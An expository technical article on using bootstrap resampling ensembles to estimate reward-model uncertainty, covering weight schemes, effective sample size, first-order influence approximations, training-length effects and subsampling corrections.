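# Bootstrap resampling for reward-model uncertainty: resampling weights, effective sample size and what ensemble variance shows

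## Reward models and the idea of the bootstrap

A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI model reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict that choice. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. A simpler use is to sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both uses depend on scores for responses that nobody has compared, and the reward model learned to score from a finite and partly accidental set of comparisons. If the same people had compared responses in a different month, they would have produced different data and therefore a somewhat different reward model.

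Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a reward model's scores would change if it were trained on a different sample of data, without collecting that data. Developers retrain the model several times, each time on a randomly reweighted copy of the data they already have, and measure how much the scores vary. The retrained models form an ensemble, and the variance of their scores on the same input is the ensemble variance. The method comes from statistics, where it has a long record with simple estimates such as means and medians. But a reward model is a large neural network whose scores also change when only the random seed for training changes, so working out what the ensemble variance measures takes some care.

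### From comparisons to scores

One training example, a preference pair, consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label saying which of them the judge preferred. To connect labels with scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

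p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, that means minimising the log-loss over the n pairs:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

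A pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the sum, while a pair it ranks wrongly by 3 points adds about 3. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses this loss as the standard one.

The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless for a single reward model, but two members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison and still score each response ten points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a median or minimum over such members is meaningless, and so is a variance.

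Much of the variance in an ensemble's scores can cancel when two responses are compared. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten scoring heads (small final layers that turn a network's internal representation into a score) on one shared, frozen language model, all with the same data. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the variance of the preferred response's score across the ten heads averaged 4.71. The variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged 0.09, so almost all the apparent disagreement cancelled. On chat questions the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so a good deal of real disagreement remained. The cancellation occurs because each training pair changes a linear head only along the difference between the two responses' representations.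 Whatever the representations have in common therefore keeps adding roughly the random amount it started with to both scores.

The simplest remedy is to compute the variance on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Another is to subtract each member's average score on a common set of responses to the prompt from all its scores for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues make the correction during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores of a pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses a similar penalty and warns that without it the standard deviations can be misleadingly large. Shifting all of a member's scores to mean zero is a weaker fix for language reward models, because it removes only one constant per member, while the loss leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

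### Bias, variance and two sources of randomness

A fitted reward model depends on the dataset D and on the random seed s, which sets the starting values of any new layers and the order in which training visits the pairs. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat a trained network in just this way, as a deterministic function of the two. Let Δ̂(D, s) be the score difference that such a model assigns to two particular responses, and let Δ* be the true difference, meaning the log-odds with which judges actually prefer one to the other. Now imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with new data and a new seed each time. The distance between the average Δ̂ and Δ* is the bias, the scatter of Δ̂ around its own average is the variance, and together they make up the expected squared error:

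E[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] = (E[Δ̂] − Δ*)² + Var(Δ̂).

Machine-learning researchers more often distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, usually citing Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Suppose 70 in 100 judges would prefer the first response. The next judge's label is a biased coin toss with variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This variance is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data cannot reduce it. Not knowing whether the figure is 70 or 55 is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model can reduce. *RewardUQ* notes that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the label and none is in the underlying score. The randomness still affects the learned scores indirectly, through the training labels.

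Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that epistemic uncertainty includes bias as well as variance, because bias is also error that better modelling could reduce. Ensemble methods show variance but leave out bias. Bias can arise from regularisation, the standard practice of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. If every member of an ensemble has the same bias, the members agree but are all wrong.

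The variance itself splits in two by the law of total variance:

Var(Δ̂) = Var_D(E_s[Δ̂ | D]) + E_D[Var_s(Δ̂ | D)].

The first term, the data-sampling variance, measures how much the average over all seeds varies from dataset to dataset. The other term, the seed variance, is the variance between seeds on a fixed dataset, averaged over datasets. For example, if dataset A gives score differences of 1.0 and 1.4 under two seeds, and dataset B gives 0.2 and 0.6, the dataset averages are 1.2 and 0.4, so the data-sampling variance is 0.16. The variance within each dataset is 0.04, so the seed variance is also 0.04, and the two terms add up to 0.20, the variance of all four numbers. Jiménez and colleagues use this split and call the seed part "procedural". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the split as one case of a rule that covers a wider family of losses.

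Seed variance is easy to estimate with enough compute, by retraining on the same data with different seeds. Estimating data-sampling variance requires more datasets. Jiménez and colleagues used a synthetic regression problem, so they could generate 20 datasets and train ten networks on each. For a reward model, each new dataset would require another round of human annotation, and nobody commissions twenty rounds to check how reliable the first one is.

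### Letting the sample stand in for the population

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, offered a way around this problem. A statistician has n observations from an unknown distribution F and wants to know how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Efron puts probability 1/n on each observation, which defines a known distribution F̂, then draws new samples of size n from F̂ with replacement and recomputes the estimate on each. Jain and Bates call this the "plug-in" principle. The observed sample stands in for the population, so refitting on resamples imitates collecting new data. Efron himself argued only that the answer would be exactly right if F were equal to F̂, and that F̂ lies in the middle of the distributions that could plausibly have produced the data.

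For a simple proportion, the bootstrap reproduces the textbook variance formula. The sample median was a harder test. The jackknife, an older method that leaves out one observation at a time, is known to fail there. Efron simulated 200 samples of 13 observations each and used the bootstrap to estimate a scaled measure of the median's error, whose true value was 0.95. The estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across samples, so they were close on average but could be off by a third in any given sample.

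Applied to a reward model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from n preference pairs and choose the number of members, B.
2. For each member, draw n resampling weights: random non-negative numbers with mean 1. In Efron's version a pair's weight is the number of times it comes up in n draws with replacement.
3. Give the member its own random seed, or give all members the same seed to keep that source of variation out.
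4. Train the member on the weighted loss −(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)), keeping its weights unchanged through every pass over the data.
5. Score the same responses with all B members, and take score differences within each prompt.
6. For each difference, compute the average Δ̄ over members and the ensemble variance, (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (Δ̂_b − Δ̄)².

The choice in step 2 matters because the variance of the weights determines how far each refit departs from the original. The choice in step 3 matters because, if every member gets a new seed, the result estimates the sum of data-sampling variance and seed variance, and the two can't be separated. Jain and Bates separate them by training several seeds on every resample, which requires a hundred networks for ten seeds and ten resamples. More members make the variance estimate more precise. If the scores are roughly normal, a variance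 computed from B members has a relative standard error of √(2/(B − 1)), which is about 47% with ten members and 100% with three.

Efron's reasoning may not carry over to networks of this size. Jain and Bates prove that a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty becomes correct as the amount of data grows. However, their proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its parameters, and they concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. A resample also contains only pairs from the original sample, so if none of them involves medical advice, reweighting cannot add one.

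### How it entered reward learning

Reward learning used the bootstrap before reward models scored text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements of which of two short video clips looked better. Their reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores went into the Bradley-Terry formula. The data D was a list of triples, each made up of two clips and the judgement. They normally used three reward predictors, trained each one on |D| triples drawn from D with replacement, normalised each predictor separately, and averaged the results. Normalising is enough to make the predictors comparable here because, without prompts and with clips of equal length, each predictor has a single free constant. For each predictor they also held out a fraction 1/e of the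 data, about 37%, as a validation set, presumably because |D| draws with replacement miss that share of the triples on average. They used the validation set to tune regularisation, keeping the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Christiano and colleagues used the ensemble variance to decide what to ask people next, not to measure error. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and sent out those on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and their ablations, which removed one component at a time, supported that judgment. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random.

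The ablation of the ensemble is harder to interpret because it changes two things from the full method. A single predictor provides no disagreement to rank queries by, so that run also chose its queries at random. It is fairer to compare it with the run that kept the ensemble and randomised the queries. The paper plots both runs but draws no conclusion from comparing them, and instead stresses the poor performance of predictors trained only on comparisons from the start of training. No run kept the ensemble and dropped the resampling, so the experiments don't show whether drawing with replacement did anything that three different seeds would not have done.

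Later descriptions of the 2017 system tend to omit its resampling. *RewardUQ* lists it among ensembles whose members differ by seed, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) cites it as a precedent for varying the seed. Gleave and Irving applied resampling to language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). For each ensemble member, they randomly initialised the final layer and gave each preference pair a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability.

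Researchers still disagree about what an ensemble should vary. The argument for resampling is that a spread computed on one fixed dataset contains no data-sampling variance, however many seeds are used. Others find that varying the seed is enough. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that different initialisations alone made the reward functions diverse enough, and Jain and Bates, despite their work on the bootstrap, found that seeds accounted for the larger part of the variation in their experiments. There is also a case for looking beyond both, because ensemble members can share an error that neither new weights nor new seeds will remove. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every reward model in their ensemble scored a long-winded reply as good, although it failed to answer the user.

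## How resampling weights set effective sample size and perturbation strength

The choice of resampling weights determines how much data each ensemble member effectively learns from and how widely the members scatter around the model trained on the original pairs. That scatter determines whether the ensemble variance is the right size to estimate data-sampling variance. To a good approximation, the effective sample size and the scatter depend only on the variance of the weights.

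In shorter notation, the weighted loss that each member minimises over its parameters θ is

L_w(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), with E[wᵢ] = 1,

where ℓᵢ is the log-loss on preference pair i. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. *Generalized bootstrap for estimating equations* covers Efron's bootstrap, the jackknife and several later methods with this one form, in which only the distribution of the weights differs. The variance of that distribution, τ², is the perturbation strength.

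### Four ways to draw the weights

The weights in Efron's nonparametric bootstrap are counts that follow a multinomial distribution, each with variance 1 − 1/n. *Bootstrap consistency for general double/debiased machine learning estimators* (2026) derives that, for large n, about n·e⁻¹/m! of the n pairs are drawn exactly m times. With 10,000 pairs, about 3,679 are never drawn, 3,679 are drawn once, 1,839 twice, 613 three times and 190 more than three times.

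Multinomial counts depend slightly on one another because they must add up to n. Poisson weights remove this constraint, since each pair's count is drawn independently from a Poisson distribution with mean and variance 1. In *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, Owen and Eckles (2012) prefer independent weights for very large datasets because multinomial draws require coordination between the machines that store different parts of the data. For large n, the two schemes are practically the same.

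Gleave and Irving use the double-or-nothing bootstrap, which gives each pair a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability. Owen and Eckles relate it to the half-sampling methods that McCarthy described in 1969. Since the remaining pairs all have the same weight, each ensemble member trains on a random half of the data, with about half the compute.

The Bayesian bootstrap (Rubin, 1981) assumes that the population contains only the n values in the sample, in unknown proportions ω₁, …, ωₙ, and infers those proportions from having seen each value once. *Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (Inácio de Carvalho, de Carvalho and Branscum, 2018) gives the derivation. Rubin's prior is proportional to Π ωᵢ⁻¹ and the likelihood is proportional to Π ωᵢ, so the two cancel and the posterior is uniform over all sets of proportions, which is the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. A set of proportions,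 scaled into weights that sum to n, can be drawn by taking n independent values from the exponential distribution with mean 1, written Exp(1), and dividing each by their average. No weight is exactly zero, but in 10,000 pairs about 950 weights fall below 0.1 and about 500 exceed 3.

Rubin wrote that the Bayesian bootstrap, like Efron's method, rests on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that the results of both are generally sensitive to them. The oddest assumption is that values that don't appear in the sample have probability zero.

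Newton and Raftery applied Rubin's weights to fitted models in 1994. Their weighted likelihood bootstrap multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a random weight, finds the parameters that maximise the sum, and repeats with new weights. They treated these parameter values as approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior, with an optional correction step. The Bradley-Terry log-loss is a negative log-likelihood, so retraining a reward model with normalised exponential weights is a weighted likelihood bootstrap without the correction. *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* (Newton, Polson and Xu, 2018) extended the method to models with a regularisation penalty, including a neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

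Newton and colleagues also put a random weight on the penalty. In a regression on 442 diabetes patients, fixing that weight at 1 generally gave narrower distributions, so part of the spread had come from varying the regularisation. To estimate data-sampling variance alone, it is better to keep the penalty fixed. Rescaling Poisson and double-or-nothing weights to average exactly 1 helps for the same reason. Without rescaling, a member whose weights sum to more than n is less regularised than the rest, by about 1% in a typical draw with 10,000 pairs and 10% with 100.

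### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste data. To see how much, take n independent measurements, each with variance s², and average them with fixed weights. The weighted average has variance s² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of k measurements has variance s²/k. The two are equal when

k = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which is the effective sample size. With mean weight 1, Σwᵢ is about n. The average of wᵢ² is the variance plus the squared mean, τ² + 1, so Σwᵢ² is about n(1 + τ²). Therefore

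effective sample size ≈ n² / (n(1 + τ²)) = n / (1 + τ²).

All four schemes have τ² ≈ 1, so their effective sample size is about n/2. They differ in how many distinct pairs each ensemble member is trained on. The expected values for n = 10,000 are as follows.

| Weights | τ² | Effective sample size | Distinct pairs | Share of pairs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial (nonparametric bootstrap) | 0.9999 | 5,000 | 6,321 | 63% |
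| Poisson(1) | 1 | 5,000 | 6,321 | 63% |
| Double-or-nothing | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Dirichlet(1, …, 1) (Bayesian bootstrap) | 0.9998 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

Under double-or-nothing weights, the effective sample size equals the number of distinct pairs kept. If K pairs survive, each with weight 2, the formula gives (2K)²/(4K) = K. A multinomial member trains on about 1,300 more pairs but gains no precision from them, because its weights are uneven. The Dirichlet member trains on every pair and gains no precision from the extra ones either, for the same reason.

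The difference matters more for rare kinds of pair. Suppose only three pairs in the dataset concern tax law. A multinomial or Poisson ensemble member gives all three zero weight with probability 0.37³, or about 5%, and a double-or-nothing member does so with probability 12.5%. A Dirichlet member always gives each pair some weight.

### How far a refit moves

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the unweighted loss, gᵢ the gradient of ℓᵢ at θ̂, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss there (the Hessian). Because θ̂ is a minimum, the gradients cancel: Σgᵢ = 0. With new weights the minimum moves to θ̂_w, where the weighted gradients cancel instead. If the move is small, a first-order expansion of that condition gives

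(1/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ + H(θ̂_w − θ̂) ≈ 0.

Subtracting the sum that equals zero and solving for the change gives

θ̂_w − θ̂ ≈ −H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1) gᵢ.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives this as the first term of a series and gives the later terms for cases where the first is not accurate enough. Statisticians call the first-order version the infinitesimal jackknife, and machine-learning researchers usually speak of influence functions.

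For a reward model, the gradient of the loss on pair i is gᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ)∇Δᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed label and Δᵢ is the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The factor multiplying ∇Δᵢ has magnitude 0.05 for a pair with pᵢ = 0.95 and 0.8 for a pair with pᵢ = 0.2. Reweighting therefore acts mainly through the pairs that the model fits badly.

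The variance follows directly. With independent weights of variance τ²,

Var_w(θ̂_w) ≈ τ² · H⁻¹VH⁻¹ / n, where V = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Multinomial weights are not independent, but their slight negative correlation exactly offsets the shortfall of 1/n in their variance.

For newly collected data, the same expansion around the true parameters θ* gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹(1/n)Σgᵢ(θ*), whose variance is about H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n. This is the standard large-sample estimate of data-sampling variance, known as the sandwich estimate because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹. The resampling variance is τ² times this estimate. The same factor relates the two variances of the score difference between any two responses, because that difference is linear in the parameters to first order.

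When τ² = 1, the ensemble variance estimates data-sampling variance without correction. Owen and Eckles prove the corresponding result for sample means, where the expected bootstrap variance depends on the weights only through τ². *Bootstrap consistency for general semiparametric M-estimation*, a 2009 paper, covers a much wider class of estimators and describes the scale of the weights with a constant c. This constant is 1 for the nonparametric and Bayesian bootstraps and √2 for the double bootstrap, which resamples from a resample. The double bootstrap's raw variance is therefore about twice the data-sampling variance.

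A stronger perturbation always reduces effective sample size because it adds variance to each member's error. Chance error in the original sample contributes one unit of data-sampling variance, and the member's weights add τ² units. The total, 1 + τ², is the variance of a model trained on n/(1 + τ²) fresh pairs. With τ² = 1, each member's standard error is √2 times that of a model trained on all the original pairs. Averaging B members shrinks the weights' contribution to τ²/B, so the ensemble's mean score loses little precision. With τ² = 1 and ten members, its variance is 1.1 units, before counting any contribution from the seeds.

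Beyond this, the shape of the weight distribution has only a small effect. Owen and Eckles calculate that a variance estimate from B refits has a relative variance of about (2 + κ(κₓ + 3)/n)/B, where κ and κₓ are the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of the weights and of the data. For the weights, κ is −2 for double-or-nothing, 1 for Poisson and 6 for exponential. With 10,000 observations and roughly normal data, exponential weights add only 0.0018 to the 2. With 20 observations, they add 0.9, while double-or-nothing weights subtract 0.3. For scores that depend on very few pairs, double-or-nothing weights therefore give a steadier variance estimate, but they also leave out all the relevant pairs more often.

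### A hundred comparisons of two responses

Suppose the dataset consists of 100 comparisons of the same two responses, and the first response won 70 of them. The model learns only the score gap Δ. The loss is smallest where σ(Δ) = 0.7, so Δ̂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

At that gap the gradient is −0.3 for each win and +0.7 for each loss, and 70 × (−0.3) + 30 × 0.7 = 0, as it should. The second derivative H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average squared gradient V is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is also 0.21. The sandwich estimate is therefore

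0.21 / (100 × 0.21²) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.22. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.42 to 1.28, or from a 60% to a 78% win rate.

In a refit where the wins have a total weight of 74 and the losses 26, the exact new gap is ln(74/26) = 1.05, an increase of 0.20. The first-order formula approximates this increase as (4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7)/21 = 0.19.

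Over many refits, without the linear approximation, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.22 with multinomial, Poisson or Dirichlet weights and 0.23 with double-or-nothing. All four schemes recover the textbook answer, even though double-or-nothing discards about half the comparisons in each refit and Dirichlet weighting discards none.

### Turning the perturbation up or down

The Bayesian bootstrap draws its weights from Dirichlet(1, …, 1), and replacing this with Dirichlet(α, …, α) makes the perturbation strength adjustable. When the weights are scaled to mean 1, their variance is (n − 1)/(nα + 1), or about 1/α for large n, and the effective sample size is about nα/(1 + α). In practice, one draws gamma-distributed values with shape α and divides them by their average. *Moment Consistency of the Exchangeably Weighted Bootstrap for Semiparametric M-Estimation* (2011) lists shape 4 as one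 option alongside the exponential, which is the gamma distribution with shape 1.

A perturbation strength τ other than 1 makes intervals too narrow or too wide unless they are corrected. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, derive how often a nominal 95% interval then contains the true value in large samples. For this family, that proportion is 2Φ(1.96τ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies their formula and adds a first-order approximation of the standard deviation for the 70-of-100 example.

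| α | τ² | Effective sample size (n = 10,000) | Standard deviation of the 0.85 gap | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 8,000 | 0.11 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6,667 | 0.15 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 95% |
| ½ | 2 | 3,333 | 0.31 | 99.4% |

Lopes and colleagues also simulated 1,000 skewed (log-normal) datasets at each sample size and computed intervals for the mean. With 200 observations, Dirichlet weights with α = ½ gave intervals 1.41 times as wide as those for α = 1, matching the predicted √2, and these wider intervals covered the true mean 99.6% of the time. Coverage was 92.4% for multinomial weights and 92.3% for Dirichlet weights with α = 1. With 20 observations, coverage for both fell to about 88%. Calibrated weights reproduce the large-sample variance, but they don't correct the errors that arise when the sample is too small for large-sample theory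 to apply.

One can also use a weaker perturbation and rescale the resulting spread. With α = 4, each ensemble member keeps an effective sample size of 8,000 out of 10,000 pairs, and multiplying the resampling variance by 4 corrects for the weaker perturbation. Lopes and colleagues apply the same idea to a scheme that keeps every observation once and adds n random copies. Its perturbation strength is ½, and before rescaling, its intervals covered the mean only 75% to 82% of the time. After they multiplied the deviations by √2, coverage matched that of the ordinary Bayesian bootstrap almost exactly.

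Rescaling is riskier for reward models because it also multiplies the seed variance. Suppose the data-sampling variance and the seed variance are both 0.04. Members with α = 4 and different seeds would have an ensemble variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.20, but the true total is 0.08. Anyone who uses weak perturbations has to estimate the seed variance separately and subtract it before rescaling.

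Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, instead picks the α whose predictions best fit held-out data. This is reasonable if the aim is a good predictive interval, but the chosen α then compensates for every source of error, so the spread no longer isolates data-sampling variance. Results were mixed. On California house prices, Gibson's nominal 95% intervals covered 89% of cases, while Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time, covered 95%. Gibson used the first-order formula rather than retraining the network, and warns that the formula can understate uncertainty when the model is overparameterised, the loss is far from quadratic or the perturbation is large. Reward models built on large language models are overparameterised, and τ² = 1 is not a small perturbation.

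### When the network fits every label

If the first response in the example instead wins all 100 comparisons, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, because a larger gap always fits better. Reweighting doesn't help, since the first response also wins every comparison in every resample. The bootstrap estimates therefore show no uncertainty about which response is better or by how much, although a response with a true win rate of 97% would win all 100 comparisons about 5% of the time.

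This extreme case is closer to ordinary preference data than the 70–30 split, because most pairs appear once, with one label. A network with enough parameters can fit every label, including the mistaken ones. As every pᵢ approaches 1, the gradients and H approach zero, and the first-order formula becomes unstable. Resampling can fail well before that point. As Lopes and colleagues note, El Karoui and Purdom showed in 2018 that it can give inconsistent answers even in linear regression if the number of parameters is a fixed fraction of the number of observations.

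As a simplified case, take a pair in such a network with weight w and features that no other pair shares, and let m be its margin, the preferred response's reward minus the other's. For large m the log-loss is close to e^(−m), so gradient descent raises the margin at a rate proportional to w·e^(−m). After training time t the margin is about ln(wt), up to a constant. A pair with weight 3 therefore has a margin about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 larger than a pair with weight 1, and this difference stays the same as both margins grow. A pair with weight 0.01 takes a hundred times as long as a pair with weight 1 to reach a given margin. A pair with weight 0 contributes no gradient, so training doesn't change its margin.

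Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights fades in this way in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), no clear relationship remained. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, compared with 78% of random seeds under a single weighting. This comparison overstates the weightings' relative agreement, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine seeds. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

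They had expected this from theory for simpler models. A linear classifier trained with log-loss on perfectly separable data converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on the positions of the training points and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later analyzed the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that a linear classifier's final boundary does depend on the weights if the loss falls off polynomially, but the Bradley-Terry log-loss falls off exponentially.

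In Byrd and Lipton's most important result for bootstrapping, networks trained with part of one class missing shifted their predictions towards the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. If that carries over to reward models trained until they fit every label, Dirichlet weights would have little effect, and the ensemble variance would shrink towards seed variance. Multinomial and double-or-nothing members would still differ, because each multinomial member lacks a different 37% of the pairs and each double-or-nothing member lacks a different 50%. The number of distinct pairs would then be a better guide to the size of the perturbation than τ², but the resulting spread might not match data-sampling variance.

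How far this applies depends on the length of training. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples of two digits and 10 of the others. With ordinary training, the network distinguished the two rare digits from each other only at around step 183, while with reweighting it had improved evenly on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified model, the weights change how fast the network learns each distinction but not the end point. A reward model that sees each pair once or twice is therefore likely to be still in the early phase, where weights matter. In that phase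 a pair with weight 0.01 has almost no effect, so the 100% in the table for the Bayesian bootstrap overstates how much of the data a member learns from.

The effect of the weights also depends on regularisation. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout did not. They found this unsatisfying because the influence of the weights then depends on a setting that people choose for other reasons. Loss weighting may also affect larger models less than smaller ones, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

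All of this evidence comes from classifiers with fixed weights on whole classes. Bootstrap weights vary from pair to pair and rarely exceed 10, so applying the results to reward models involves some guesswork. A direct check is to train two ensembles with the same seeds, one with Dirichlet weights and the other with double-or-nothing weights. The first-order formula predicts the same ensemble variance for both. If the double-or-nothing ensemble varies much more, the pairs with zero weight are causing the extra variance, and the formula does not describe that model.

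### Keeping the weights fixed during training

Each ensemble member needs to keep the same weights throughout training. The algorithm of Newton and colleagues draws one set of weights and then solves the whole optimisation problem for that set. If a training script instead draws new weights in each epoch, a pair's average weight over E epochs has variance τ²/E. Three epochs cut the resampling variance to roughly a third, and in the 70-of-100 example the standard deviation would drop from 0.22 to 0.13. The member also sees pairs that it missed in earlier epochs. Over three epochs, it sees 87.5% of the pairs at least once with double-or-nothing draws and 95% with multinomial draws. With enough epochs, every member trains on essentially the same data, and the changing weights add only the kind of noise that random mini-batches (the small groups of pairs used for each update) already produce.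 The supposed bootstrap would then estimate something close to seed variance.

It is safest to compute each weight from the ensemble member's number and a permanent identifier for the pair, so that shuffling the data or restarting a run can't change it. Some training code divides each mini-batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch, which makes a pair's influence depend on the other pairs in the batch. With one pair per batch, any nonzero weight cancels, since wᵢℓᵢ/wᵢ = ℓᵢ, so the weights only distinguish pairs with weight zero from the rest. Dividing by the number of pairs in the batch avoids this problem.

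## Training each member on fewer pairs

Developers can also train each ensemble member on a random sample of m of the n preference pairs, where m is smaller than n. This is easy to set up and takes less compute. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws the pairs with replacement, while subsampling draws them without replacement. The sample size changes the perturbation strength, so the ensemble variance needs a correction before it estimates data-sampling variance.

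### Perturbation strength and effective sample size

With replacement, each of the m draws picks a given pair with probability 1/n. The number of times that the pair comes up has mean m/n and, for large n, a variance of about m/n, the value that *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) gives for resamples of this kind. Multiplying the counts by n/m turns them into weights with mean 1 and multiplies their variance by (n/m)², so

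τ² ≈ (n/m)² × (m/n) = n/m.

The general formula n/(1 + τ²) then gives an effective sample size of nm/(n + m). All m draws miss a given pair with probability about e^(−m/n), so a member trains on about n(1 − e^(−m/n)) distinct pairs.

In subsampling, a pair has weight n/m with probability m/n and weight 0 otherwise. The average squared weight is n/m, and subtracting the squared mean gives

τ² ≈ n/m − 1 = (n − m)/m.

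The effective sample size is m, as it should be for m equally weighted pairs. For n = 10,000 the figures are as follows.

| Scheme | m | τ² | Effective sample size | Distinct pairs | Correction to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 1,000 | 10 | 909 | 952 | × 0.1 |
| With replacement | 5,000 | 2 | 3,333 | 3,935 | × 0.5 |
| With replacement | 9,000 | 1.11 | 4,737 | 5,934 | × 0.9 |
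| Without replacement | 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | × 0.11 |
| Without replacement | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | × 1 |
| Without replacement | 9,000 | 0.11 | 9,000 | 9,000 | × 9 |

At m = 1,000, sampling with and without replacement give nearly the same result, because few pairs are drawn twice. At m = 9,000, their τ² values differ by a factor of ten. Matching the τ² of a 90% subsample would take 90,000 draws with replacement from the 10,000 pairs. Half-size subsampling has the same τ² as the ordinary bootstrap and is nearly identical to the double-or-nothing scheme.

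More generally, m draws with replacement perturb the model about as much as a subsample of nm/(n + m) pairs. Buja and Stuetzle (2006) found in *Observations on Bagging* that averages of refitted models are very similar under the two kinds of draw when the resample sizes are matched this way.

### Correcting the spread

As before, dividing the ensemble variance by τ² recovers the data-sampling variance of a model trained on all n pairs. This means multiplying the ensemble variance by m/n if each member's m pairs are drawn with replacement, or by m/(n − m) if they are drawn without replacement.

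Members trained on m draws scatter like models trained on m fresh pairs, so their variance is n/m times too large, and multiplying it by m/n corrects this. Subsamples scatter less because they overlap. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) notes that two random subsets, each containing a share q of the data, have about q² of the data in common. Two 90% subsamples therefore share about 81% of the dataset, and each contains only about 9% that the other lacks. For a sample mean, Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997) show in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* that the overlap multiplies the variance by 1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1), or about 1 − m/n. The correction factor for subsamples is therefore m/n divided by this amount, which is about m/(n − m).

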